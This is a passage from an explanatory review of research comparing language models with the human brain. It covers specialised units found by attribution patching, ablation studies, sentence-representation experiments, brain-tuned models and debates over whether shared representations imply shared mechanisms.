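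2. Run the model on both prompts and record each unit's activation just before the answer.
3. Calculate how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" would change if the unit's activation rose slightly. This rate of change is called the gradient.
4. Multiply the difference between the two activations by the gradient.

For unit *i*, with activation *z* and gradient *g*, the score is

*scoreᵢ* = (*zᵢ*(keys) − *zᵢ*(key)) · *gᵢ*

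These three invented units show why both parts of the formula are needed.

| Unit | Activation for "keys" | Activation for "key" | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Unit A distinguishes the plural from the singular and affects the verb. Unit B also distinguishes them but doesn't affect the verb, while unit C affects the verb but is equally active for both prompts. Unit A's score means that setting it to its "key" activation should weaken the preference for "are" by about 0.6. This is approximate because a gradient describes small changes, and the actual change may be large.

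Han and colleagues added up each unit's scores over all the pairs in a task, usually about a thousand. They kept the 0.1% of units with the highest positive totals, or 1,311 to 2,523 units depending on the model.

### Results for 46 tasks

Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of their top units on average, and two tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. Each percentage is again the number of shared units divided by the number of distinct units in the two sets combined. With 2,000 units per task, that is about 457 and 117 shared units. Two random sets of that size would share about two, so even tasks from different domains overlap far more than expected by chance.

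To check that the units mattered, the researchers ablated the top units for one task while the model did another. They replaced the units' activations with those from the altered version of the second task's prompt, rather than setting them to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss in other domains |
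|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The average of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for about two thirds of the within-domain pairs. Nine of the 20 formal reasoning tasks are arithmetic, and some differ only in whether they use digits or number words, so they would be expected to share units. Weighting the four domains equally gives average losses of about 19 and 2.4 points, still a large difference. For social reasoning alone, the difference after ablation was not statistically significant.

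Ablating language units lowered scores in the other domains by less than half a point, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues found that removing theirs left models unable to do any verbal task. The two methods select different units. Attribution patching compares prompts such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", which require the same reading, so it cancels out most of the processing that lets a model understand either one. It finds units that determine a particular choice, such as which form of a verb to use, while AlKhamissi and colleagues' localizer finds units that respond to sentences in general. The small loss therefore does not show that a model can reason without processing language.

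The ablation method does not explain the result either. When Han and colleagues also set the language units to zero in one Qwen model, accuracy fell by 8.5 points on other language tasks and by 0.7 points on non-language tasks.

They illustrated the separation by asking that model about two rubber bands, one of which had spent several days in a hot car. When they set its top language units to zero, the model described the physics correctly but made grammatical mistakes. When they set its top physical reasoning units to zero, it wrote grammatical sentences but drew the wrong conclusions. This is only one example, and it used the top 5% of units instead of the top 0.1%.

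The overall result also depends on how many units are selected. At the top 0.05%, overlap was 5.4 times as high within domains as across them, but at the top 5% it was only 1.4 times as high (14.1% against 10.2%). Those figures are close to the 0.15 and 0.11 that Hanna and colleagues found for connections, so the two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. The most influential units for a task are fairly specialised, and they work alongside many others that serve several domains.

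### A model that could not do the tasks

Tasks in one domain also use similar words. Physical problems mention materials, for example, and social problems mention feelings, so the divisions might come from the wording of the prompts rather than from any reasoning. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with the smallest GPT-2, which can process such words but fails at most of the reasoning. It got both versions of a language problem right 77% of the time, compared with 3% for formal reasoning, 5% for physical and 9% for social. Guessing would give 25%, but the model tended to give the same answer to both versions, so it scored lower on the reasoning problems.

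GPT-2's units showed a weak separation between language and everything else, but no clear separation among the three kinds of reasoning. Shared vocabulary alone therefore doesn't seem to create the full pattern. The comparison is limited, though, because attribution patching has little difference to trace if a model gives the same answer to both prompts, and GPT-2 is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models. Following one large model through its training would be a better test.

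In a separate control, the researchers measured how similar the prompts were. They tried to recover the four domains from the words in the prompts, from three kinds of embedding, and from the overlap of units. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, unit overlap scored 0.78. The best alternative, a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, scored 0.39, and word counts scored 0.12. Tasks in the same domain still shared more units after the researchers adjusted for similarity of meaning, but adjusting for the sentence model's similarity scores reduced this effect more than adjusting for the other measures, so meaning accounts for part of the grouping.

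### Whether tasks or text supply the divisions

These controls do not fully account for the form of the answers. The answer to a sum is usually a number, and the researchers measured units just before the answer, so they could have mistaken a unit that makes any number more likely for an arithmetic unit.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found that the circuits a model used depended more on its task than on the symbols it read or wrote. They gave sums such as 2 * 1 + 3, written in digits or in words, to five models with up to about 8 billion weights. The models had to calculate the answer in some prompts and only spell out the expression in others. The circuits for calculating in digits and in words were similar to each other, but not to the circuits for spelling out the same expression.

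They also tested whether models use the same circuit for nested structure in sentences and arithmetic. In "6 + 2 * 5", a model had to identify the part to calculate first, and in "many students study", it had to find the main word of the most deeply nested phrase. Neither circuit worked for the other task. Some experiments on people have found that the structure of a sum affects how they process the structure of a sentence, and vice versa, so brains may separate the two less completely than these models do. But Kisako and colleagues warn that a few shared connections can be very important, so low overlap does not prove that two circuits are independent.

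The training text might still explain the separation in a broader way. People write about sums in textbooks and about feelings in novels, and a model could learn to separate subjects that writers already separate. If writers do this partly because of how their brains work, the model's similarity to brains would not have arisen independently.

Networks that never learned from text provide some evidence against this explanation. Han and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which an image network trained on both faces and objects developed a separate subnetwork for each. They also cite a 2019 experiment in which small recurrent networks trained on many tasks developed groups of units that were each active in only one task. Training on different tasks can evidently divide a network even without text. Neither experiment shows that physical and social reasoning, for example, would separate in a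 model whose training text always mixed them.

The match with human brain networks is also partly an assumption. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains based on what neuroscientists know about each network in general, and many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. The models separate the four groups of tasks, but human brains might group some of them differently.

### Specialisation without an energy cost

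One explanation for specialised brain areas is that they save energy. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and active neurons use a lot of it. If separate groups of neurons handle separate tasks, most of them can stay inactive at any given time. This explanation is hard to test using brains alone, because activity takes energy in every brain, so there is no brain without this constraint to compare against.

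Brains face pressure to save energy by limiting neural activity. Language models face no such pressure in training, which penalises poor predictions but not having many active units. Han and colleagues conclude that pressure to save energy is not necessary for specialisation, which also appears in language models. That pressure may still have helped produce specialisation as brains evolved, since the same result can have more than one cause.

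Han and colleagues suggest that brains and language models both specialise to prevent interference. Predicting the end of a detective novel may require following the grammar, eliminating suspects, judging their motives and working out the path of a bullet, all at once. If the same units did all of this, the patterns for different tasks could get mixed up, and learning to do one task better could make the model worse at another.

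The experiments did not test this explanation, and superposition complicates it, because features that seldom occur together can share units with little interference. Interference should therefore matter most between kinds of reasoning that often appear in the same passage, and researchers could check whether models separate those kinds most.

### Communities of modules and the brains of birds

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, found a more distributed organisation. They linked sets of test questions to the cognitive skills they require, and removed parts of three models from the Llama 2 family to see which parts the models needed for each set. They combined the results into a network connecting skills with modules, their name for components much larger than single units. They then used an algorithm to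 find communities, which are groups with many connections among their members.

Each community of modules had its own mixture of skills, but the skills did not group by cognitive function, such as memory or social cognition. The researchers then trained the models further on particular skills. Training only the community associated with a skill changed the weights most, but it gave no clear advantage in accuracy over training an equal number of random modules, and training all the modules worked best.

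Bhandari and colleagues liken this to the brains of birds and small mammals, which they say have specialised parts but depend heavily on interaction between them. They contrast it with the human brain, where communities are more distinct, and with the octopus, where separate parts of the nervous system can act on their own. The comparison is an analogy, because they did not analyse recordings from any of these animals.

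Part of the conflict with Han and colleagues probably comes from the size of the parts studied. If units for arithmetic and units for social reasoning lie in the same large component, a study of whole components will find that the component serves both. The training experiment also tested learning, and random modules may learn a skill as well as any others even if the model's existing ability depends on particular units. The choice of models matters too, since the Llama 2 family is older and less capable than the models Han and colleagues used, and their results for GPT-2 suggest that the divisions depend on a model's ability.

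### Specialised units without separate regions

The human language network consists of patches of brain tissue with identifiable locations. In the models that Han and colleagues studied, the top units for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, with some language units also in early layers. A unit's position within a layer has no significance, because engineers could reorder the feed-forward units, along with their weights, without changing the model's output.

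Even within a domain, two tasks typically share less than a quarter of their top units. The human language network is much more unified, and responds to both word meanings and sentence structure. "Functional specialisation" describes the evidence better than "modules", if a module means a self-contained part with its own location.

The difference affects what a localizer can find. fMRI can reveal a language area only where neurons with similar jobs lie close together, because each voxel combines the activity of many neurons. If neurons for language and arithmetic were mixed in the cortex as the corresponding units are in a transformer's layers, a scanner could show the same patch responding to both.

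## Whether similar representations mean similar mechanisms

Two sentences from a story usually differ in words, topic and grammar at the same time. A model that represents only which words occur can therefore show the same similarities between sentences as the brain does. To test whether brains and models represent sentences in the same way, researchers need sentences that are similar under one kind of representation and different under another.

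### Sentences that share words but not meanings

*When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025) used 108 sentences, in six sets of 18. Each set began with a base sentence, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants added details like a time or place, and others replaced the subject, verb or object. The critical variants kept the words but swapped their roles, as in "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

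Thirty people read every sentence four times in a high-resolution fMRI scanner and answered occasional questions about the meaning. The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare activity in the language network with four kinds of model. The table gives the correlations for the 918 pairs whose sentences came from the same set and so shared most of their words.

| Model | How it represents a sentence | Correlation with brain activity |
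|---|---|---|
| Word average | The average of the words' static embeddings | −0.204 |
| Transformers | One vector for the sentence (average result for five transformers) | −0.045 |
| Meaning graph | A diagram that links the event to its participants | 0.047 |
| Role model | A separate static embedding for each role, such as who acts and what they act on | 0.070 |

The word average cannot distinguish a sentence from its swapped version, because both contain the same words. The role model treats the two sentences as quite different, because it compares the cameraman in one with the director in the other, each being the person who does the bringing. Transformers fell between these two models, and the swapped sentences were more alike in the transformers than in the readers' brain activity.

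Across all 5,778 pairs, most of which shared few words, every model had a positive correlation, and the transformers did no better than the word average. The transformers' weakness therefore appears only when the words stay nearly the same, which seldom happens in a story. This fits Kauf and colleagues' finding that brain scores depend mostly on word meaning.

GPT-4's behavior suggests that transformers can register who did what to whom. When Fodor and colleagues asked it to rate how similar the sentences in each pair were, its ratings correlated at 0.838 with those of 502 people who had not been scanned. GPT-4 also assigned the roles for the role model, so the information that gave that model its advantage came from a transformer. The researchers claim only that transformers do not arrange whole sentences as the brain does. An encoding model is a less strict test and might still find information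 about roles in the transformers' vectors.

Unlike GPT-2, most of the transformers in the main comparison were designed to produce a single vector for a sentence. Llama 3, which predicts the next word, gave similar results from its fifth layer onwards. Two earlier layers had slightly positive correlations, but these seemed to reflect the length and appearance of the sentences.

The evidence about the brain has weaknesses too. The best correlation was only 0.070, and the human similarity ratings barely correlated with brain activity. If the activity mainly reflected what the sentences meant, the ratings should have matched it better. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too different, because the raters compared two sentences directly while the people in the scanner read one at a time. Long sentences also produced similar activity whatever they meant. This could have distorted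 the correlations, because adding details makes a sentence longer and reduces the proportion of words it shares with others. However, the order of the models was much the same after the researchers adjusted for this effect.

The peer reviews published with *When word order matters* raise further problems. One reviewer notes that the meaning graph and role model matched the visual cortex best, and that they matched other regions less well after the researchers controlled for visual cortex activity. The similarity formula also differed between models, and two formulas applied to the same meaning graphs gave different results. The reviewer adds that one transformer beat every other model over the full set of sentences. The experiment is good evidence that the brain and these transformers give different weight to sentence structure, but much weaker evidence that the brain uses anything like the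 role model.

According to The India Forum (2026), David Poeppel and others used magnetoencephalography to record brain activity in Mandarin and English speakers, and asked people to guess missing words. The effect of a word's predictability on brain activity depended on the word's position in its phrase or clause, but language models' predictions showed no such pattern. The India Forum concludes that people first group words into phrases and then predict within them, whereas models have no stage that builds structure. The conclusion about models goes too far, because comparing their predictions with human responses reveals little about what happens inside them. An and colleagues had already found units that track phrases and sentences in six language models.

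### Training a model towards or away from the brain

Measuring how similar a model is to the brain cannot show whether the model's abilities depend on that similarity. Mariya Toneva's group has tried to find out by changing the similarity and observing what else changes. In 2019 Toneva was among the first researchers to fine-tune a language model, BERT, on brain recordings. Toneva and others later used this method, called brain-tuning, on a speech model, which became better at tasks that depend on meaning.

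Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, also did the opposite. They started from BERT, the smallest GPT-2 and a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights. Their recordings came from eight people reading the *Harry Potter* chapter that Toneva and Wehbe used, and six people reading stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*.

They added a second output to each model, which tried to predict the fMRI recordings from the model's last layer. Training improved this output in the usual way, but it adjusted the rest of the model in the opposite direction, to make the layer's activations less useful for the prediction. The model also kept practising its original task of predicting words. The total loss was

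loss = 0.1 · *L*(words) + 10 · *L*(brain)

where *L*(words) is the model's error in predicting words and *L*(brain) is minus the average squared correlation between predicted and recorded activity. The square matters because a correlation of −0.3 reveals as much about the recording as one of 0.3.

The control models went through the same training, but with the brain images shuffled so that they no longer matched the text. Merlin and Toneva compared an altered model with its control only if the two predicted words about equally well and the altered model predicted brain activity significantly worse. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, the models for six of the eight participants met these conditions.

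They then used more than 200 datasets to test what linguistic information each model contained. For each dataset, they trained a small classifier to recover something from the model's activations, such as a word's part of speech or which noun a pronoun refers to. The control models did significantly better overall. The next table shows the areas of language in which the difference was significant for each model and set of recordings.

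| Model | *Harry Potter* | Radio stories |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Syntax, semantics, morphology, discourse and reasoning | Syntax and semantics |
| Llama 3.2 | Syntax and semantics | Syntax and morphology |
| GPT-2 | Overall difference not significant (*p* = 0.055) | Inconsistent results |

When Merlin and Toneva averaged over all six combinations, the difference was not significant in any single area. The evidence for weaker syntax and semantics therefore comes from BERT and Llama. With GPT-2 and the radio stories, the training had weakened the model's predictions of brain activity less, which may explain the inconsistent results.

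In a further experiment, Merlin and Toneva trained models to predict brain activity better. These brain-tuned models beat the controls in every combination, and their average advantage was significant for syntax and semantics. They also beat the original models in most combinations.

### What the training removed

Merlin and Toneva conclude that a model must resemble the brain to keep its linguistic competence. But the training they used may have removed linguistic information directly. Brain activity during reading depends partly on the words and grammar of the text, so a model trained to make the recordings hard to predict has to discard the features of the text used to predict them. If those features include information about parts of speech, a classifier for parts of speech will do worse, whether or not similarity to a brain matters in itself.

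Suppose the researchers had replaced the recordings with a list of every word's part of speech. Training a model so that the list can't be predicted from its representations would also lower its grammar scores, but that wouldn't show that language models need to resemble the list.

The shuffled control shows that the harm does not come from this style of training alone, but it cannot show whether the brain's representations are particularly important. Shuffled recordings have no consistent relation to the text, so the control training had no linguistic information to remove. A better control would remove an equal amount of information about something else that depends on the text, such as the sound of a narrator reading it. If removing information about the brain did more harm, that would be evidence that the brain's representations are particularly important. The similar performance at predicting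 words does not replace such a control, because Merlin and Toneva measured it only on other parts of the same chapter or stories.

Brain-tuning avoids this objection because it adds information. But its control models were unsuitable because, unlike the brain-tuned models, they had gone through the reversed training. That training could have damaged them, which would account for part of the brain-tuned models' advantage. The fairer comparison, with the original models, gave mixed results.

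Larger models may also benefit from brain data. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* reports an experiment on ten models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Researchers shifted the models' activations along directions that the models shared with fMRI recordings of people doing tasks. Reasoning accuracy rose by up to 13 percentage points, and the gain was separate from what training on language alone provided. This suggests that brain recordings contain information a model can use, but a model can use that information without working as a brain does.

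Ordinary training also shows that a model's similarity to the brain does not always rise with its ability. The same review describes a study that compared brain scores at 34 points during training on 300 billion tokens. The scores peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens and then levelled off or fell. They followed the models' formal competence rather than their functional competence.

### Two programs with matching representations

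Even if a model and a brain held exactly the same information, they could have computed it in different ways. For example, two programs that read a string of brackets could both keep track of how deeply nested the brackets are, but compute the depth differently.

Program A stores two numbers, its position in the string and the current depth. At each bracket, it adds 1 to the position, adds 1 to the depth for an opening bracket or subtracts 1 for a closing one, then discards the bracket. Program B keeps the whole string. At each bracket, it goes back to the beginning and counts the opening and closing brackets so far. This is what each program stores as it reads the string "(()())".

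| Bracket | Position (A) | Depth (A) | Opening brackets (B) | Closing brackets (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ( | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| ) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ( | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| ) | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| ) | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The two pairs of numbers are linearly related:

position = opening + closing

depth = opening − closing

A linear regression could therefore predict program A's numbers perfectly from program B's, and vice versa. Representational similarity analysis would also give a perfect score, because the distance between any two rows is √2 times as large in A as in B. Neither method could reveal that one program updates a running total while the other recounts everything.

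Interfering with the programs reveals the difference between them. Adding 1 to program A's depth after the third bracket makes every later depth too high by 1. If someone adds 1 to program B's count of opening brackets at the same point, the next count will still be correct, because B starts each count afresh. Deleting the first bracket from B's memory would make its later counts wrong, but A would be unaffected because it no longer stores that bracket.

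Listeners and transformers differ in a similar way, since only transformers keep an exact record of earlier words. The example is much neater than any real comparison, because encoding models predict only part of the recorded activity, so even more mechanisms could fit the results. As Paris and Finn point out, a single layer of a language model may contain thousands of features, and any combination of them could be responsible for a good prediction.

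### The case for a shared code

Nastase, Zada, Goldberg and Hasson make the most ambitious recent case for similarity in *Neuron* (October 2026). Their argument has five steps:

1. Language models produce fluent language without any built-in grammar. They learn statistical patterns and represent every kind of structure, from word endings to meaning, as positions and directions in one space.
2. Groups of neurons represent sights and movements in a similar way, and neurons in language areas also respond to mixtures of features and to context.
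3. A linear regression on a model's embeddings can predict patterns of brain activity for words it was not fitted to, in new contexts. The model and the brain therefore arrange words in similar ways.
4. Brains and models have therefore converged on the same kind of code, in which information is distributed across many units.
5. If models can master language without the constructs of formal linguistics, perhaps brains do not need them either.

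The first four steps concern representations, and Nastase and colleagues grant that the linear fit alone cannot establish a shared algorithm. They write that researchers would need to compare models chosen on theoretical grounds and run experiments that distinguish between them to support a more specific claim.

Nastase and colleagues distinguish rules, which are compact and symbolic, from conventions, which are complex regularities learned from experience. On their view, someone who says "the keys to the cabinet were missing" has learned many interconnected conventions and fits each new sentence into them, rather than having learned a rule that verbs agree with their subjects.

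They offer two kinds of support. First, syntax and word meaning seem to involve the same brain areas. Second, Kumar, Sumers and colleagues found that the changes BERT's attention heads made to each word's vector predicted fMRI recordings of people listening to stories much better than grammatical relations that ignored context. Some of these heads appear to specialise in a grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its direct object, but they are also influenced by whether the result makes sense.

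Syntax and meaning can be partly distinct in a language model even when the same units carry both. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) shows that the average of a model's vectors for many sentences with the same grammatical structure approximates the syntactic information in each one. Averaging the vectors for sentences with the same content does the same for meaning.

Nastase and colleagues also warn against reading rules into a model. Researchers may be able to recover something like a grammatical tree from its activations, but that does not show that the model computes with trees. This argument also holds for the brain, since predicting its activity from embeddings does not show that it computes with what the embeddings represent.

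### Murphy's reply

Murphy replied that similarity leaves the mechanism underdetermined, which means that the evidence is compatible with more than one mechanism. The reasoning behind this objection can be set out in four steps:

1. A good linear fit shows that a model and a brain recording contain some of the same information.
2. Different mechanisms can produce the same information, as the two bracket programs do.
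3. A good fit therefore cannot show which of these mechanisms the brain uses.
4. So the fit is no reason to reject a theory in which the brain builds sentences by rules.

The first three steps are consistent with what Nastase and colleagues concede. They disagree with the fourth, because they treat the success of language models as a reason to look for a new kind of theory. Their strongest point is that systems of explicit rules never handled everyday language, while language models do. This shows that a system can learn language from statistical patterns and removes one old reason for thinking that rules must be innate, but it doesn't show that human brains have no rules.

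A system may also use a distributed code and follow symbolic rules at the same time. Both bracket programs follow a rule, and engineers could spread their numbers across thousands of units so that no single unit held the depth. Recordings would then show a distributed code, but the system would still be counting brackets. Similarly, the part of a language model that best predicts brain activity might encode grammatical structure, which would be consistent with either view.

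Defenders of rules sometimes raise a related objection, that neural networks are just the physical parts of a symbolic system. Nastase and colleagues reply using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. They argue that language models differ from symbolic systems at all three levels, since the models' task is to reproduce conventions rather than find rules, and they transform vectors rather than symbols. This may be true of language models, but the dispute is over whether it is true of brains.

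The word-order experiment by Fodor and colleagues distinguishes between models that make different predictions. Its results give some support to explicit structure, though the successful role-based model also used embeddings learned from statistics, so it was partly symbolic and partly distributed. Nastase and colleagues argue that results from such experiments often fail to generalise, and they could object that isolated, carefully controlled sentences are unlike normal language. But ordinary stories seldom distinguish between these models, so researchers need both kinds of material.

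Nastase and colleagues have a reasonable case so far that brains and models both use distributed codes with some similarities in arrangement. Murphy is right that this leaves the mechanism underdetermined, but that doesn't make all mechanisms equally likely. Evidence about timing and experiments that interfere with a system can rule some out. Schönmann and colleagues showed how this can work when they found that supposed signs of prediction in brain activity also appeared in recordings of a narrator's voice.

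Researchers can easily switch parts of a model off and on, and doing so may show that the parts most like a brain are not the ones that perform its computation. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head? Not the Ones that Compute* (2026) reaches this conclusion about attention heads, using recordings of people's eye movements and of electrical activity from their scalps. Comparable experiments on the human brain are much harder, because researchers cannot switch off a chosen set of neurons and then restore it.

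### Prediction and explanation

In November 2026 Brunton and Mineault debated in the *Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity also explain it. The answer depends partly on what one wants from an explanation. Tide tables based only on past tides can be accurate for years without any account of the moon's gravity. They are enough for a fisherman, but they explain little about why tides happen.

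Accurate prediction has practical uses in neuroscience. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* describes a decoder that uses a language model to reconstruct the gist of what a person is hearing or imagining from fMRI recordings, if the person cooperates. The decoder needs only a reliable relation between the model and the recordings, so it would work equally well if the brain and the model processed language in completely different ways.

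Prediction can also lead to an explanation. Tuckute and others used a language model to find sentences that excite or suppress the brain's language network, then found that the strength of the response depended mainly on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was. This explains more than the model's predictions alone because it identifies properties that researchers can vary and test. Nastase and colleagues similarly suggest treating language models like laboratory animals, which researchers can study in ways that are impossible with people.

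A language model's ability to predict brain recordings helps explain the brain only if the prediction reflects language processing. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) tests this unusually strictly by comparing language models with simpler explanations of the same recordings. These controls could account for all 146 results that had looked like matches between a model and the brain. Some earlier findings may still hold, because a strict test can miss real similarities that are small or that overlap with simple features. But a high brain score does not by itself establish that a match reflects language processing.

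The linguists Sathvik Nair and Colin Phillips argue in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that explaining how people predict words takes more than the probabilities a model assigns to them, according to a University of Maryland (2026) summary. They were responding to Futrell and Mahowald, who are optimistic about what language models can offer linguistics. In their reply to the commentaries, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald hold that understanding language in either a brain or a model requires concepts from linguistic theory. Researchers can therefore be optimistic about language models without accepting Nastase and colleagues' view that brains may not need those concepts.

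Neuroscientists' limited knowledge of the brain also makes mechanisms hard to compare. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) judges language models by a standard under which a model explains a brain mechanism only if the model's steps correspond to steps in the brain. Researchers know every step in a transformer and know the stages of human vision fairly well, but they have no comparable account of the stages by which a brain gets from words to the meaning of a sentence. Without one, they cannot say whether a language model that predicts brain activity goes through the same steps.
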